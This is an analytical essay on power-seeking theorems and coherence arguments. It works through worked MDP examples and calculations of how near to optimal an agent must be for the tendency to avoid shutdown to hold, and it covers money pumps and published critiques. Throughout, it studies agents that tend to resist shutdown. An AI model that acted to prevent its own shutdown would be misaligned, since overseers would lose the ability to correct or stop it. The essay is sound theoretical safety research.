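# How near to optimal behavior must be for power-seeking and coherence conclusions to apply

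## What optimal, nearly optimal and coherent mean

AI safety research draws on two bodies of mathematics that describe how an ideally rational agent behaves. One comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by collecting numerical rewards. Power-seeking theorems in this field show that in many environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open and avoids shutdown. The other comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. A long-standing argument in that field holds that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it poorer.

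The power-seeking and coherence conclusions both describe perfect agents, and no perfect agents exist. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the first power-seeking theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, but left the step from optimal behavior to the behavior of trained systems for later work. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, consider it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever build a near-optimal agent for real-world goals, though they allow that one may be achievable in a closed setting such as chess. So it matters how large an error an agent can make before these conclusions stop applying, and that depends on what counts as an error.

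### A choice among four doors

An example agent starts in a hallway with four doors. One leads to shutdown, and the others lead to a workshop, a library and a yard. Whichever door the agent takes, it stays on the other side for good.

Such a situation is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here, the hallway and the four destinations), a set of actions (the doors) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each state after each action. In this example, each door leads to one place with certainty. A reward function assigns each state a number. Shutdown is also a state, and its reward need not be low. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the choice can be random.

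Most agents care about more than the next step, so the model also needs a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value. The value of a policy π from a state s is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher value from any state. V^max(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from state s. If γ is 0.9 and the hallway has zero reward, entering a room with reward r and staying there is worth 0.9r + 0.81r + … = 9r.

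| Door | Reward | Value from the hallway | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Yard | 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Shutdown | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Library | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

The optimal policy enters the workshop. A different reward function could make another choice optimal. If the four rewards were drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, shutdown would be optimal with probability 1/4. The power-seeking theorems extend this kind of counting to environments with much more structure.

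Gunter and colleagues list three limits of the model: it assumes a fixed policy, a finite number of states, and an agent that can fully observe the state. The first matters less than it seems to, because we can count the agent's memory as part of the state. A learning agent then follows a fixed policy while its memory changes.

### Three ways to be nearly optimal

The strictest notion requires a policy to be near-optimal at every state. Gunter and colleagues call a policy ε-optimal if V^π(s) > V^max(s) − ε for all s, meaning that from any state the agent does less than ε worse than the best it could do from there. This applies even to states the agent would never reach by its own choices. For example, a chess program that is ε-optimal in this sense plays well from every legal position, including absurd ones.

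A weaker notion requires closeness on average, from the states in which the agent usually starts. What this permits follows from an identity called the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford presented in 2002 and which appears in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025). Apply it to an imperfect policy and an optimal one, and it gives the shortfall from a starting state as

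V^max(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average cost of the agent's actions.

The loss from an action is the expected return the agent gives up by taking that action once and acting optimally afterward. An agent's total shortfall from optimal return is proportional to the average loss over the states it visits, with early visits weighted more heavily than late ones. The same relation holds when both quantities are averaged over the usual starting states. A state that the agent almost never enters therefore adds almost nothing to the total, even if the agent behaves very badly there.

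A system can also be nearly optimal in the sense that it scores about as well as anything could on a finite set of tested situations. Developers of trained systems usually have this kind of evidence. It is a good deal weaker than it looks because, as Gunter and colleagues point out, the possible inputs to a neural network vastly outnumber those in its training and testing.

A policy that is close to optimal on tested inputs may not be close to optimal at every state. Suppose the building has a second hallway with the same four doors, and testers never place the agent there. One policy takes the workshop door from both hallways, while another takes the workshop door from the first hallway and the shutdown door from the second. Their test scores are identical, but the second policy falls short of optimal by 2.7 in the second hallway. A policy that is within ε of optimal at every state, however,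 is also within ε on average over any collection of starting states, including the ones the testers chose.

### The margin

A short lemma connects near-optimality to the theorems about optimal agents. Suppose every policy that lacks some property, such as avoiding shutdown, falls short of the best achievable value by at least Δ, called the margin. Then every policy within ε of optimal has the property whenever ε < Δ, because a policy without it would fall short by more than ε.

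Among policies in the four-door example that always take the same door, the only one that ends in shutdown falls 2.7 short of optimal. The margin for "does not shut down" is therefore 2.7, so any such policy within 2 of optimal avoids shutdown. It may still pick the yard, because the lemma guarantees only that the policy avoids shutdown.

The margin can be zero when policies can randomize. An agent that enters the workshop with probability 0.999 and shuts down with probability 0.001 loses only 0.0027, and shrinking the probability of shutdown makes that loss as small as one likes. Every exactly optimal policy has the property "never shuts down, with any probability", but no positive ε guarantees it, so the margin for this property is zero. In general, when the margin is zero, the theorem may be true of optimal agents but implies nothing about imperfect ones.

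The remedy is to claim only that shutdown is unlikely. A policy that shuts down with probability p loses at least 2.7p, so a policy within ε of optimal shuts down with probability below ε/2.7. An agent within 0.27 of optimal shuts down less than 10% of the time. This weakening is close to unavoidable for language models, which usually sample each piece of text from a distribution that gives every possible output some chance, however small. Gunter and colleagues similarly weaken the opposite property. They want to show that a model does reach shutdown, and they allow a safe policy of this random kind a small probability of failing to do so.

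Errors in an agent's estimates count twice as much as errors in its score. If the agent picks the door it estimates to be best, and each estimate may be off by as much as x, then in the worst case it underrates the workshop by x and overrates shutdown by x, which closes a gap of 2x. Its estimates must therefore be accurate to within 1.35, half the margin, to guarantee that it avoids shutdown. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) uses similar reasoning in a proof about agents that maximize their long-run average reward. There, every suboptimal policy trails the best by at least δ₁. If a learned model of the environment gets each policy's average reward right to within less than δ₁/2, then any policy that is optimal in the model is exactly optimal in reality.

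How strict a given ε is depends on the scale of the rewards, the discount rate γ and the rewards' relative sizes. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the margin ten times larger, though the agent's situation has not changed. With the rewards in the table, the margin against shutdown is 0.3 when γ is 0.5 and 29.7 when γ is 0.99, so an ε of 1 would be too loose to rule out shutdown in the first case but tight enough in the second. At the original discount rate, raising shutdown's reward from 0.5 to 0.79 cuts the margin from 2.7 to 0.09.

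ε and Δ must also measure the same thing. We can infer little from a margin at one state about an agent that is close to optimal only on average, because its average loss can be small even if its loss at a rare state is large. If an agent is close to optimal only on tested inputs, the lemma guarantees nothing outside the test set.

### Coherent preferences and the money pump

All of this assumes a reward function for scoring the agent. Decision theorists start with only the agent's preferences and ask when it behaves as though it were maximizing something.

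The classical definition of coherence uses four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity requires that if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, it is indifferent between B and some gamble over A and C. Independence requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it also likes a gamble with B as one prize at least as much as the same gamble with A in B's place.

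John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and it represents the agent's preferences if the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. For example, suppose someone ranks Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam as holiday destinations, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Their preferences can be represented by utilities of 1 for Cardiff, 3/4 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, the person's preferences determine all the other utilities.

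An agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy these axioms. Its degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Ordinary people are incoherent in predictable ways. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so the pair of preferences violates independence.

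The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave it worse off. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version from 1955. A candidate for an academic job holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a large difference in pay. The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The candidate accepts each offer and ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then repeat the trades.

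The pump works only if the candidate is willing to pay something at each step. Gustafsson therefore assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least a tiny amount to get it. Cycles like the candidate's can arise without great confusion. In another of his examples, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each case she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three.

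A candidate who knew the dean's plan in advance might escape. If only the last swap costs money, he can see that he would accept the third offer, so taking the second would leave him with A minus the fee, which he likes less than C. He therefore takes the first swap, declines the second and keeps C without paying. Gustafsson grants that this is a real weakness in the standard argument. One of the replacements in *Money-Pump Arguments* puts the payment first. The agent can buy A for a fee immediately; if it declines, it can take B; if it declines that too, it chooses between C and a free A. At the last step it would take C, and because it foresees that, it would take B at the step before. Since it prefers A with the fee to B, it pays for A at the start, though it could have had A for free by declining the first two offers.

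### Nearness without a value to fall short of

An agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function, so there is no best achievable value from which to measure a shortfall ε. One alternative is to measure how much a trader can make the agent lose through a money pump. If the candidate would pay at most ten cents for each of the three swaps in a round, the dean collects at most thirty cents a round. That loss is small, but it can add up over many rounds, and measures of exploitability differ partly in how they treat this repetition.

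Agents can also be classified by how they decide rather than by the outcomes they get. Suppose an agent in the four-door hallway always takes the door with the lowest reward. With the rewards in the table, it goes to the library, and no policy in that hallway does worse. But if the rewards of the library and the yard are swapped, it goes to the yard, and rearranging the rewards can send it through any of the four doors. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli call such decision procedures retargetable. Across all 24 arrangements of the four rewards, this agent chooses shutdown in six, as often as a perfect optimizer does.

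## The power-seeking theorems for exactly optimal policies

The power-seeking theorems also count over rearrangements of the rewards, to make precise what optimal agents "tend" to do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, assumed that each state's reward comes independently from the same distribution. The version that Turner and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2021 relies instead on symmetries of the environment. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, groups the 2021 paper with three similar ones from 2015 to 2023.

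### Options as visit distributions

The proofs begin with an environment that has states, actions and transition probabilities but no rewards yet. A policy that starts in state s produces a visit distribution, which gives the expected discounted number of time steps the agent spends in each state. If the agent in the four-door hallway enters the workshop and γ is 0.9, its visit distribution assigns 1 to the hallway, 9 to the workshop and 0 to every other state.

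Once there is a reward function R, the value of the policy is a weighted sum:

V^π(s) = Σ f(s′) × R(s′), where f(s′) is the visit distribution's entry for state s′.

For the workshop this gives 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, as before. The set of all visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent could do from that state, whatever its goal.

Some of these options are never the single best one under any reward function. Suppose a path joined the yard and the library, and the agent could alternate between them forever. Its reward would be a weighted average of the two rooms' rewards, which never exceeds the reward for staying in the better room. Turner and colleagues call an option non-dominated if some reward function makes it strictly better than every other option, and they consider only non-dominated options when comparing choices.

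### POWER

POWER measures how well an agent could do from a state, on average, across many possible goals. For a distribution D over reward functions,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over D of [V^max(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ cancels γ/(1 − γ), the total weight of all future time steps, so POWER is on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

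Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down has no choices left, so its POWER is 1/2, the expected value of one draw. An agent in the hallway can pick the best of four rooms, so its POWER is 4/5, the expected maximum of four draws. With n permanent destinations one step away, POWER is n/(n + 1).

Having to wait for options lowers POWER, so an impatient agent can have more POWER with fewer options that it can use sooner. Turner and colleagues compare a state that leads directly to two permanent destinations with one that leads to three after a one-step wait. The first state has a POWER of 2/3 at any discount rate γ. The second has a POWER of (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is larger only when γ is above 2/3.

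An action seeks POWER more than another action if it leads on average to a state with higher POWER. This comparison depends on the environment and the distribution D, and it doesn't imply that an agent with any particular goal would take the action.

### What "most reward functions" means

According to the 2021 theorems, certain actions are optimal for "most" reward functions. There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Here it refers to a count within the orbit of a single reward function, which is the set of all versions of it that result from permuting which states get which rewards. This definition requires no assumption about how likely each goal is.

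A hallway has three doors, which lead permanently to shutdown, the workshop and the yard. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes, one to each.

| Shutdown | Workshop | Yard | Optimal door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Workshop |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Workshop |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Yard |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Yard |

Shutdown is optimal in two of the six versions. The full orbit also varies the hallway's reward, but that reward is the same whichever door the agent takes, so the proportions do not change.

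The general proof works for any reward values. Suppose shutdown is strictly the best of the three under some reward function. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the workshop gives a version under which the workshop is strictly best, and swapping the rewards of shutdown and the yard gives a version under which the yard is strictly best. Different starting functions give different results under the same swap, because repeating the swap recovers the original. The two swaps also never give the same function, because the workshop is strictly best after one and the yard after the other. Each version that makes shutdown strictly best therefore has two partners of its own that do not, so shutdown is strictly best in at most a third of any orbit.

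This holds even if a developer writes a reward function that assigns 1,000 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, because two thirds of the functions in its orbit assign the 1,000 to the workshop or the yard.

Under the formal definition, action a tends to be optimal over action a′ if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favor a as favor a′, which is a weaker requirement than two to one. A single swap is enough to prove this. Turner and colleagues also apply the definition to distributions over reward functions, by permuting which states get which rewards throughout the distribution and comparing the probability that each action is optimal. They note in a footnote that developers may in practice be likelier to specify some members of an orbit than others. Counting each member once is a choice, and the theorems don't show that training gives the members equal weight.

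### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 extends the swapping argument to environments where the agent keeps moving. Let a and a′ be two actions available in state s. The main condition is that the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. This means that some relabeling of states, which may only swap them in pairs, turns every visit distribution available after a′ into one available after a.

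If this condition holds and the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a tends to lead to at least as much POWER as a′. If the same condition holds and the agent can instead reach the states beyond a or a′ from s only by taking one of those two actions or an equivalent one, then a tends to be optimal. Both results hold at every discount rate γ. If a also offers a non-dominated option outside the copy, the opposite tendency does not hold for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

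Suppose a corridor forks. The left branch leads through a lobby to one room, and the right branch leads through another lobby to two rooms. If we swap the two lobbies, and swap the left room with one of the right rooms, every left-hand route matches a right-hand route step for step. The right side also has another room, so going right tends to be optimal however patient the agent is.

Adding a second lobby to the right branch puts that branch's rooms one step farther away. No relabeling then makes the routes match, because the left-hand route reaches its room a step earlier. The proposition no longer applies, even though the right branch still has more rooms. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries this result needs as hard to satisfy.

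The proposition also covers only the next step. The authors suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, since breaking it removes options. This does not mean that the vase tends to survive. Each state of the room with the vase intact has a twin with the vase broken. Swapping the rewards of all the twins turns a goal that favors an intact vase into one that favors a broken vase, so if the agent is patient enough to care only about the final state, the two kinds of goal are equally common in each orbit. A patient agent that wants the vase broken loses nothing by waiting, so it can leave the vase intact now and break it later.

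### Agents that maximize average reward

The other main result avoids the problem of timing by considering agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. A finite journey does not affect that average, so only where the agent ends up matters. The authors describe this with recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. An agent that stays in the workshop spends 100% of its long-run time there, however long it took to arrive.

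Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run distributions, D and D′, both available from the agent's starting state. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′, in the same sense as before.
- No non-dominated long-run distribution outside D and D′ visits any state that D or D′ visits.

Under these conditions, agents that maximize average reward tend to end up in D rather than D′. The second condition keeps the swap from disturbing the agent's other options.

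Corollary 6.14 is the special case relevant to shutdown. Let D′ contain only the option of staying forever in some state x, and let D contain every other long-run option. The second condition holds because D and D′ together cover every long-run option. The first holds if the agent can stay forever in at least one other state, because swapping that state with x provides the copy. Agents maximizing average reward then tend not to end up in x. A third state where the agent can stay forever rules out the opposite tendency.

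An agent can visit a state without ending up in it. By the corollary, a robot tends not to stand still forever in the center of a room, but it may well cross the center on its way somewhere else. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave, so an agent that does not end up there must never enter it.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but discarding its score. In one position, moving left leads straight into a ghost and a "game over" screen that never changes, while moving in other directions keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. For most versions of any reward function, an agent that maximizes average reward does best by not moving left, even though few of those reward functions resemble the real score.

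The 2019 paper gives a more precise result for a small grid world from a standard AI textbook. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, 10/11 of reward functions have farsighted optimal policies that avoid a particular terminal state, which the paper uses to represent shutdown. The paper adds that if the agent will be forced into that state unless it acts, preventing this is optimal for the same 10/11 of reward functions, no matter how complex the preventive action is.

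That last claim relies on taking γ to its limit of 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, so an agent might not carry out a preventive plan that takes 500 steps. The 2021 paper shows that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER in the limit also does so when γ is close enough to 1. It leaves the corresponding link for optimality to future work.

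### Where POWER and optimality come apart

Optimal agents do not always head for the state with the most POWER, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix. An agent can go north or northeast, and the long-run outcomes available after going northeast are a strict subset of those available after going north. With rewards drawn independently and uniformly, and γ at its limit of 1, the state to the north has a POWER of 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws, and the state to the northeast has a POWER of 2/3, the expected maximum of two.

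Yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and going northeast is optimal for 2/3. For those 2/3, the agent can reach the best outcome by going northeast, and going north is a detour. POWER averages how well the agent can do, so the third outcome raises it for the northern state. Optimality depends only on which route is best for each goal, not on how much better it is.

The gap can be wider. Suppose an agent in a one-way corridor of five rooms can stay where it is or move to the next room, and the last room is shutdown. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, staying in the first room preserves a POWER of 5/6, and moving on reduces it to 4/5. But moving on is optimal for 4/5 of reward functions, because four of the five rooms lie ahead. The corollary still holds, since shutdown is the final stop for only 1/5 of reward functions, but we can't infer what agents do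 at each step from where they end up.

In both examples, the two actions lead to overlapping sets of outcomes. If two actions instead lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, then the action with the larger set tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. Shutdown fits this condition well because an agent that shuts down and one that stays on have no long-run outcomes in common.

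### The dispute over symmetry

Critics accept the proofs but argue that the conditions rarely hold outside simple, deterministic examples. Randomness is the main obstacle, because a copy must match every probability exactly.

If at least one ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, an agent that stays alive cannot guarantee that the game will end on any particular screen, so each of its long-run distributions is spread over many screens. Dying at once puts the whole distribution on a single screen. Relabeling states cannot turn a distribution concentrated on one state into one spread over many, so the theorem does not apply. The corollary does not apply either, because it needs a second state where the agent can be certain of staying. The published example still holds because, as critics point out, the ghosts in the original game seem to move randomly only when they cannot kill the player.

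A small calculation shows that the conclusion itself can fail, not just the proof. In the hallway with doors to shutdown, the workshop and the yard, suppose that an agent heading for the workshop or the yard ends up in the other one 1% of the time, while the shutdown door always works. Let the three rewards be 0, 0.995 and 1. Shutdown is optimal if its reward is 1. It is also optimal if its reward is 0.995, because heading for the room worth 1 yields only 0.99 on average. Shutdown is therefore optimal in four of the six versions, compared with two if the agent always reached the room it headed for.

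The reversal depends on two rewards being nearly equal. If the rewards are independent uniform draws, the same fault raises the share of reward functions for which shutdown is optimal only from 1/3 to about 0.337. The fault therefore breaks the claim about every orbit but barely changes the average over uniformly drawn reward functions. The argument that an almost symmetric environment almost obeys the theorems supports only the claim about averages.

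The theorems cover stochastic environments when the randomness is the same on both sides of a choice. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to a coin flip between two rooms, and the right branch offers an identical coin flip plus a third room. The swap then works as before. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "irregular stochasticity" can make the similarity condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and they list "almost similar" sets as future work. But they understate how common the problem is, because outside games and simulations, two different actions seldom have exactly matching probabilities.

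Cycles cause a related difficulty, since a relabeling can only match a cycle with another of the same length. Suppose a robot can either shut down or patrol back and forth between two rooms forever, but cannot stop in either. Its long-run reward from patrolling is the average of the two rooms' rewards. If shutdown and the two rooms are assigned rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, shutdown is optimal in four of the six possible assignments, because patrolling beats it only when shutdown has the reward of 0. If the rewards are drawn uniformly at random, shutdown is optimal exactly half the time, although patrolling involves twice as many states. To establish a tendency, we therefore have to count the separate long-run outcomes an agent could choose, not the states it could occupy.

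Where the agent can undo its actions, the theorems give little guidance about any single step. If every move is reversible, an agent can go left, come back and go right, and an average-reward maximizer loses nothing by doing so. Both first steps are then optimal for every goal. Their POWER is also nearly equal, since two states that can each reach the other in one step provably differ in POWER by at most (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 when γ is 0.99. This limits the theorems to choices that permanently rule out some future options. Shutdown is such a choice whenever the agent cannot restart itself, so the objection about reversible actions barely weakens the conclusion about shutdown. The objection about randomness weakens it more, since it applies to shutdown as much as to any other choice.

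### The limits the authors accept

All of these results concern finite, fully observable MDPs. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partially observable and say they expect the key conclusions to generalize, but they offer no proof.

Turner and colleagues also limit their results to optimal policies, and they have emphasized this limit more over time. In 2019 they wrote that their results were "ill-suited" to policies that are only ε-optimal. In the 2021 discussion section, they wrote that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but added that the field aims to improve learned policies toward optimality. They dropped that reassurance in a later revision, which cites work from 2022. There they write that they expect the rarity of optimal policies to "seriously constrain" how far the theory applies, and that the policies reinforcement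 learning produces are often different in kind from optimal ones. They define a version of POWER for suboptimal agents in the paper, but leave theorems about suboptimal policies to future work. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality and relied on retargetability instead.

Turner had become even more critical of the theory by May 2023, when he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that presents it. He called the theory correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. This objection would apply even if trained agents were very close to optimal.

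## How much error the power-seeking result tolerates

We can use the margin lemma to find how near to optimal an agent must be for the tendency to avoid shutdown to hold, whatever reward functions do in training. The margin against shutdown differs between reward functions. For the four-door agent, it came from the gap between the workshop's reward of 0.8 and shutdown's 0.5. The tendency survives an error of a given size only if most reward functions leave a gap wider than that error.

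### Shutdown against n other outcomes

Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown and n other permanent outcomes, all one step away, and always makes the same choice. Each outcome's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. Let S be the reward for shutdown and M the highest reward among the others.

It helps to measure ε per time step, by multiplying a shortfall in value by (1 − γ)/γ, the same factor that appears in the definition of POWER. The four-door agent's margin of 2.7 becomes 0.3, and it stays 0.3 at every discount rate. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, uses the same convention. (The conversion factor printed there, 1/(γ(1 − γ)), appears to be a slip, because the equations just before it give (1 − γ)/γ.)

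An ε-optimal agent may then choose any outcome whose reward is within ε of the best. Fix S for a moment. Shutdown is acceptable if all n other rewards fall below S + ε, which happens with probability (S + ε)^n, or with certainty once S is above 1 − ε. Averaging over S gives the share of reward functions for which the agent may shut down:

∫ (s + ε)^n ds from 0 to 1 − ε, plus ε = ε + (1 − ε^(n+1))/(n + 1).

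The agent must shut down if all n other rewards fall below S − ε. The share of reward functions for which this happens is

∫ (s − ε)^n ds from ε to 1 = (1 − ε)^(n+1)/(n + 1).

With no error, both formulas reduce to 1/(n + 1), the share for optimal agents. With ε = 0.1, they come apart:

| Other outcomes (n) | Must avoid shutdown | Must shut down | Either is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19.0% |
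| 2 | 56.7% | 24.3% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 80.0% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| 99 | 89.0% | under 0.001% | 11.0% |

More options strengthen the tendency, but the share in the last column never falls below ε. When there are many other outcomes, the best of them almost always has a reward close to 1, so shutdown is acceptable whenever its reward is within ε of 1. Extra options also increase the average number of acceptable choices, from 1.3 with two other outcomes to 11 with 99.

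With n outcomes besides shutdown, the share of goals that rule out shutdown is at least n/(n + 1) − ε, so a majority still do for any ε below 1/2 − 1/(n + 1). That allows an error of about 0.17 when n is 2, 0.4 when n is 9 and 0.49 when n is 99. These errors are large, since an agent choosing blindly among three outcomes would fall only 0.25 short of the best on average.

The same number, 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), is the POWER an agent loses by shutting down instead of keeping its choice among n rooms. Turner proves more generally that an ε-optimal agent attains at least its state's POWER minus ε. So if one action leads to more POWER than another, an error smaller than the difference cannot reverse their order.

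### What counts as a small error

All of this assumes that rewards spread across the whole range from 0 to 1. If they are uniform over an interval of width w, ε/w replaces ε in the formulas. For example, if rewards lie between 0.45 and 0.65, ε is still 0.1, and there are two outcomes besides shutdown, an agent must avoid shutdown for only 21% of reward functions. For 75%, it may either shut down or not. If the interval is no wider than ε, the agent may do anything. Turner states more generally that when all rewards lie between b and c, every policy is (c − b)-optimal. We therefore learn little from a claim that an agent is within 0.1 of optimal until we know how far apart its best and worst outcomes are.

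The error tolerance also depends on the shape of the reward distribution. The floor of ε in the table exists because uniform rewards have a maximum, and when there are many outcomes, several have rewards close to it. The best and second best of 100 uniform draws differ by only about 0.01 on average. If rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has no maximum, the best outcome beats the second best by 1 on average, however many outcomes there are. With 99 other outcomes and ε = 0.1, the agent then may shut down for 1.1% of reward functions and must for 0.9%, so near-optimality permits either choice for only 0.2%. Near-optimality constrains an agent more tightly when its goal makes one outcome clearly best than when it makes many outcomes almost equally good.

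If ε is instead a total shortfall in value, the result also depends on the discount rate, as the four-door margin did. Suppose there are two outcomes besides shutdown and a total shortfall of 1 is allowed. When γ is 0.5, the agent may make any choice. It must avoid shutdown for 56% of reward functions when γ is 0.9, and for 66% when γ is 0.99, which is close to the two thirds for an optimal agent.

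Measuring ε per step removes that dependence for outcomes one step away, but not for distant ones. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 will shut down in 250 steps unless it acts now. Everything after step 250 carries less than a tenth of the total weight, so the agent may let shutdown happen even if shutdown has a reward of 0 and staying on has a reward of 1. This is true only if the agent has no later chance to act, because otherwise being ε-optimal at every state will require it to act before shutdown is too close. The 2019 result about preventing shutdown therefore puts little constraint on a nearly optimal agent when shutdown is far off and the chance to prevent it is brief.

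### What n counts

The table's most favorable row needs 99 alternatives with independent rewards, but the number of alternatives depends on how the environment is modeled. Thorstad (2026) illustrates this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state could stand for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the power-seeking theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it.

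Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents really would tend to enter Dreamland, developers could remove the threat by telling them about Dreamland. If agents would instead see that its states are much alike and value them similarly, we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states, and the argument that they avoid shutdown loses its basis.

The second reply is more plausible, and the calculation above can accommodate it. Suppose there are two rooms and Dreamland has 98 states. If those states have independent rewards, an optimal agent enters Dreamland for 98% of reward functions. If they always share the same reward, the figure is 1/3, as with a single shutdown state. The same correction applies to the rooms, because 99 rooms with nearly identical rewards count as only one room in the table. So n has to count the outcomes that the agent's possible goals treat differently,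 which requires an assumption about goals that the environment's layout can't supply. The objection therefore shows that the theorems don't rest on structure alone, but the tendency remains wherever staying on offers more outcomes that goals would distinguish.

### Permitted choices and actual choices

Near-optimality rules out some policies but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones an agent follows, which limits what Turner was able to prove about ε-optimal policies. One of his theorems shows that if an action leads to strictly more POWER than another and is also strictly more likely to be optimal, both comparisons still hold for ε-optimal agents, for some ε above zero. The proof requires a discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Turner leaves the version for agents that maximize average reward, the kind covered by the shutdown corollary, as a conjecture. He also warns that the ε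 in these results may be extremely small, and says that the results "do not seem very practically interesting".

The hallway example shows that the tolerable error can be large. The theorem's weakness is that it compares only the probability that *some* ε-optimal policy takes each action. With two other outcomes and ε = 0.5, some ε-optimal policy avoids shutdown for 96% of reward functions and some ε-optimal policy accepts it for 79%, so *all* ε-optimal policies avoid it for only 21%. By the theorem's measure, avoidance is still more likely than acceptance for every ε below 1. Turner acknowledges the gap, noting that an agent might seek POWER less often because of, for example, the rule it uses to break ties.

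Predicting the agent's behavior therefore requires a model of its errors. With ε fixed at 0.1, the table below gives the share of reward functions for which the agent shuts down under each of four rules for choosing among acceptable outcomes.

| Rule | 2 other outcomes | 99 other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best | 33.3% | 1% |
| Picks at random | 33.3% | 1% |
| Shuts down whenever that is acceptable | 43.3% | 11% |
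| Stays on whenever that is acceptable | 24.3% | under 0.001% |

Random choice doesn't change the result because both it and the distribution of rewards treat every outcome alike, so each outcome is equally likely. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a much broader result for decision rules that depend only on the options' expected utilities, including several kinds that are deliberately imperfect. Their example of a rule that breaks the tendency is a "stubborn" one that always picks the same outcome, whatever the rewards.

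A less crude bias can also change how often an agent shuts down. An agent that overrates shutdown by a constant 0.1 and otherwise chooses perfectly behaves as in the third row of the table, and one that underrates it by 0.1 behaves as in the fourth. With 99 alternatives, consistently overrating shutdown by 0.1 makes it eleven times as common, while choosing at random among equally imperfect options leaves its frequency unchanged.

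The worst case is worse if the agent can randomize. Even when always shutting down would lose more than ε, an agent can remain ε-optimal by randomizing between shutdown and the best outcome, as long as the probability of shutdown stays below ε/(M − S). With ε = 0.1, an agent that always shut down with the highest probability allowed would do so 61% of the time on average with two alternatives, and 34% of the time with 99. With two alternatives, the tendency to avoid shutdown is therefore reversed. Ordinary training does not obviously produce such an agent, but ε-optimality alone does not rule it out.

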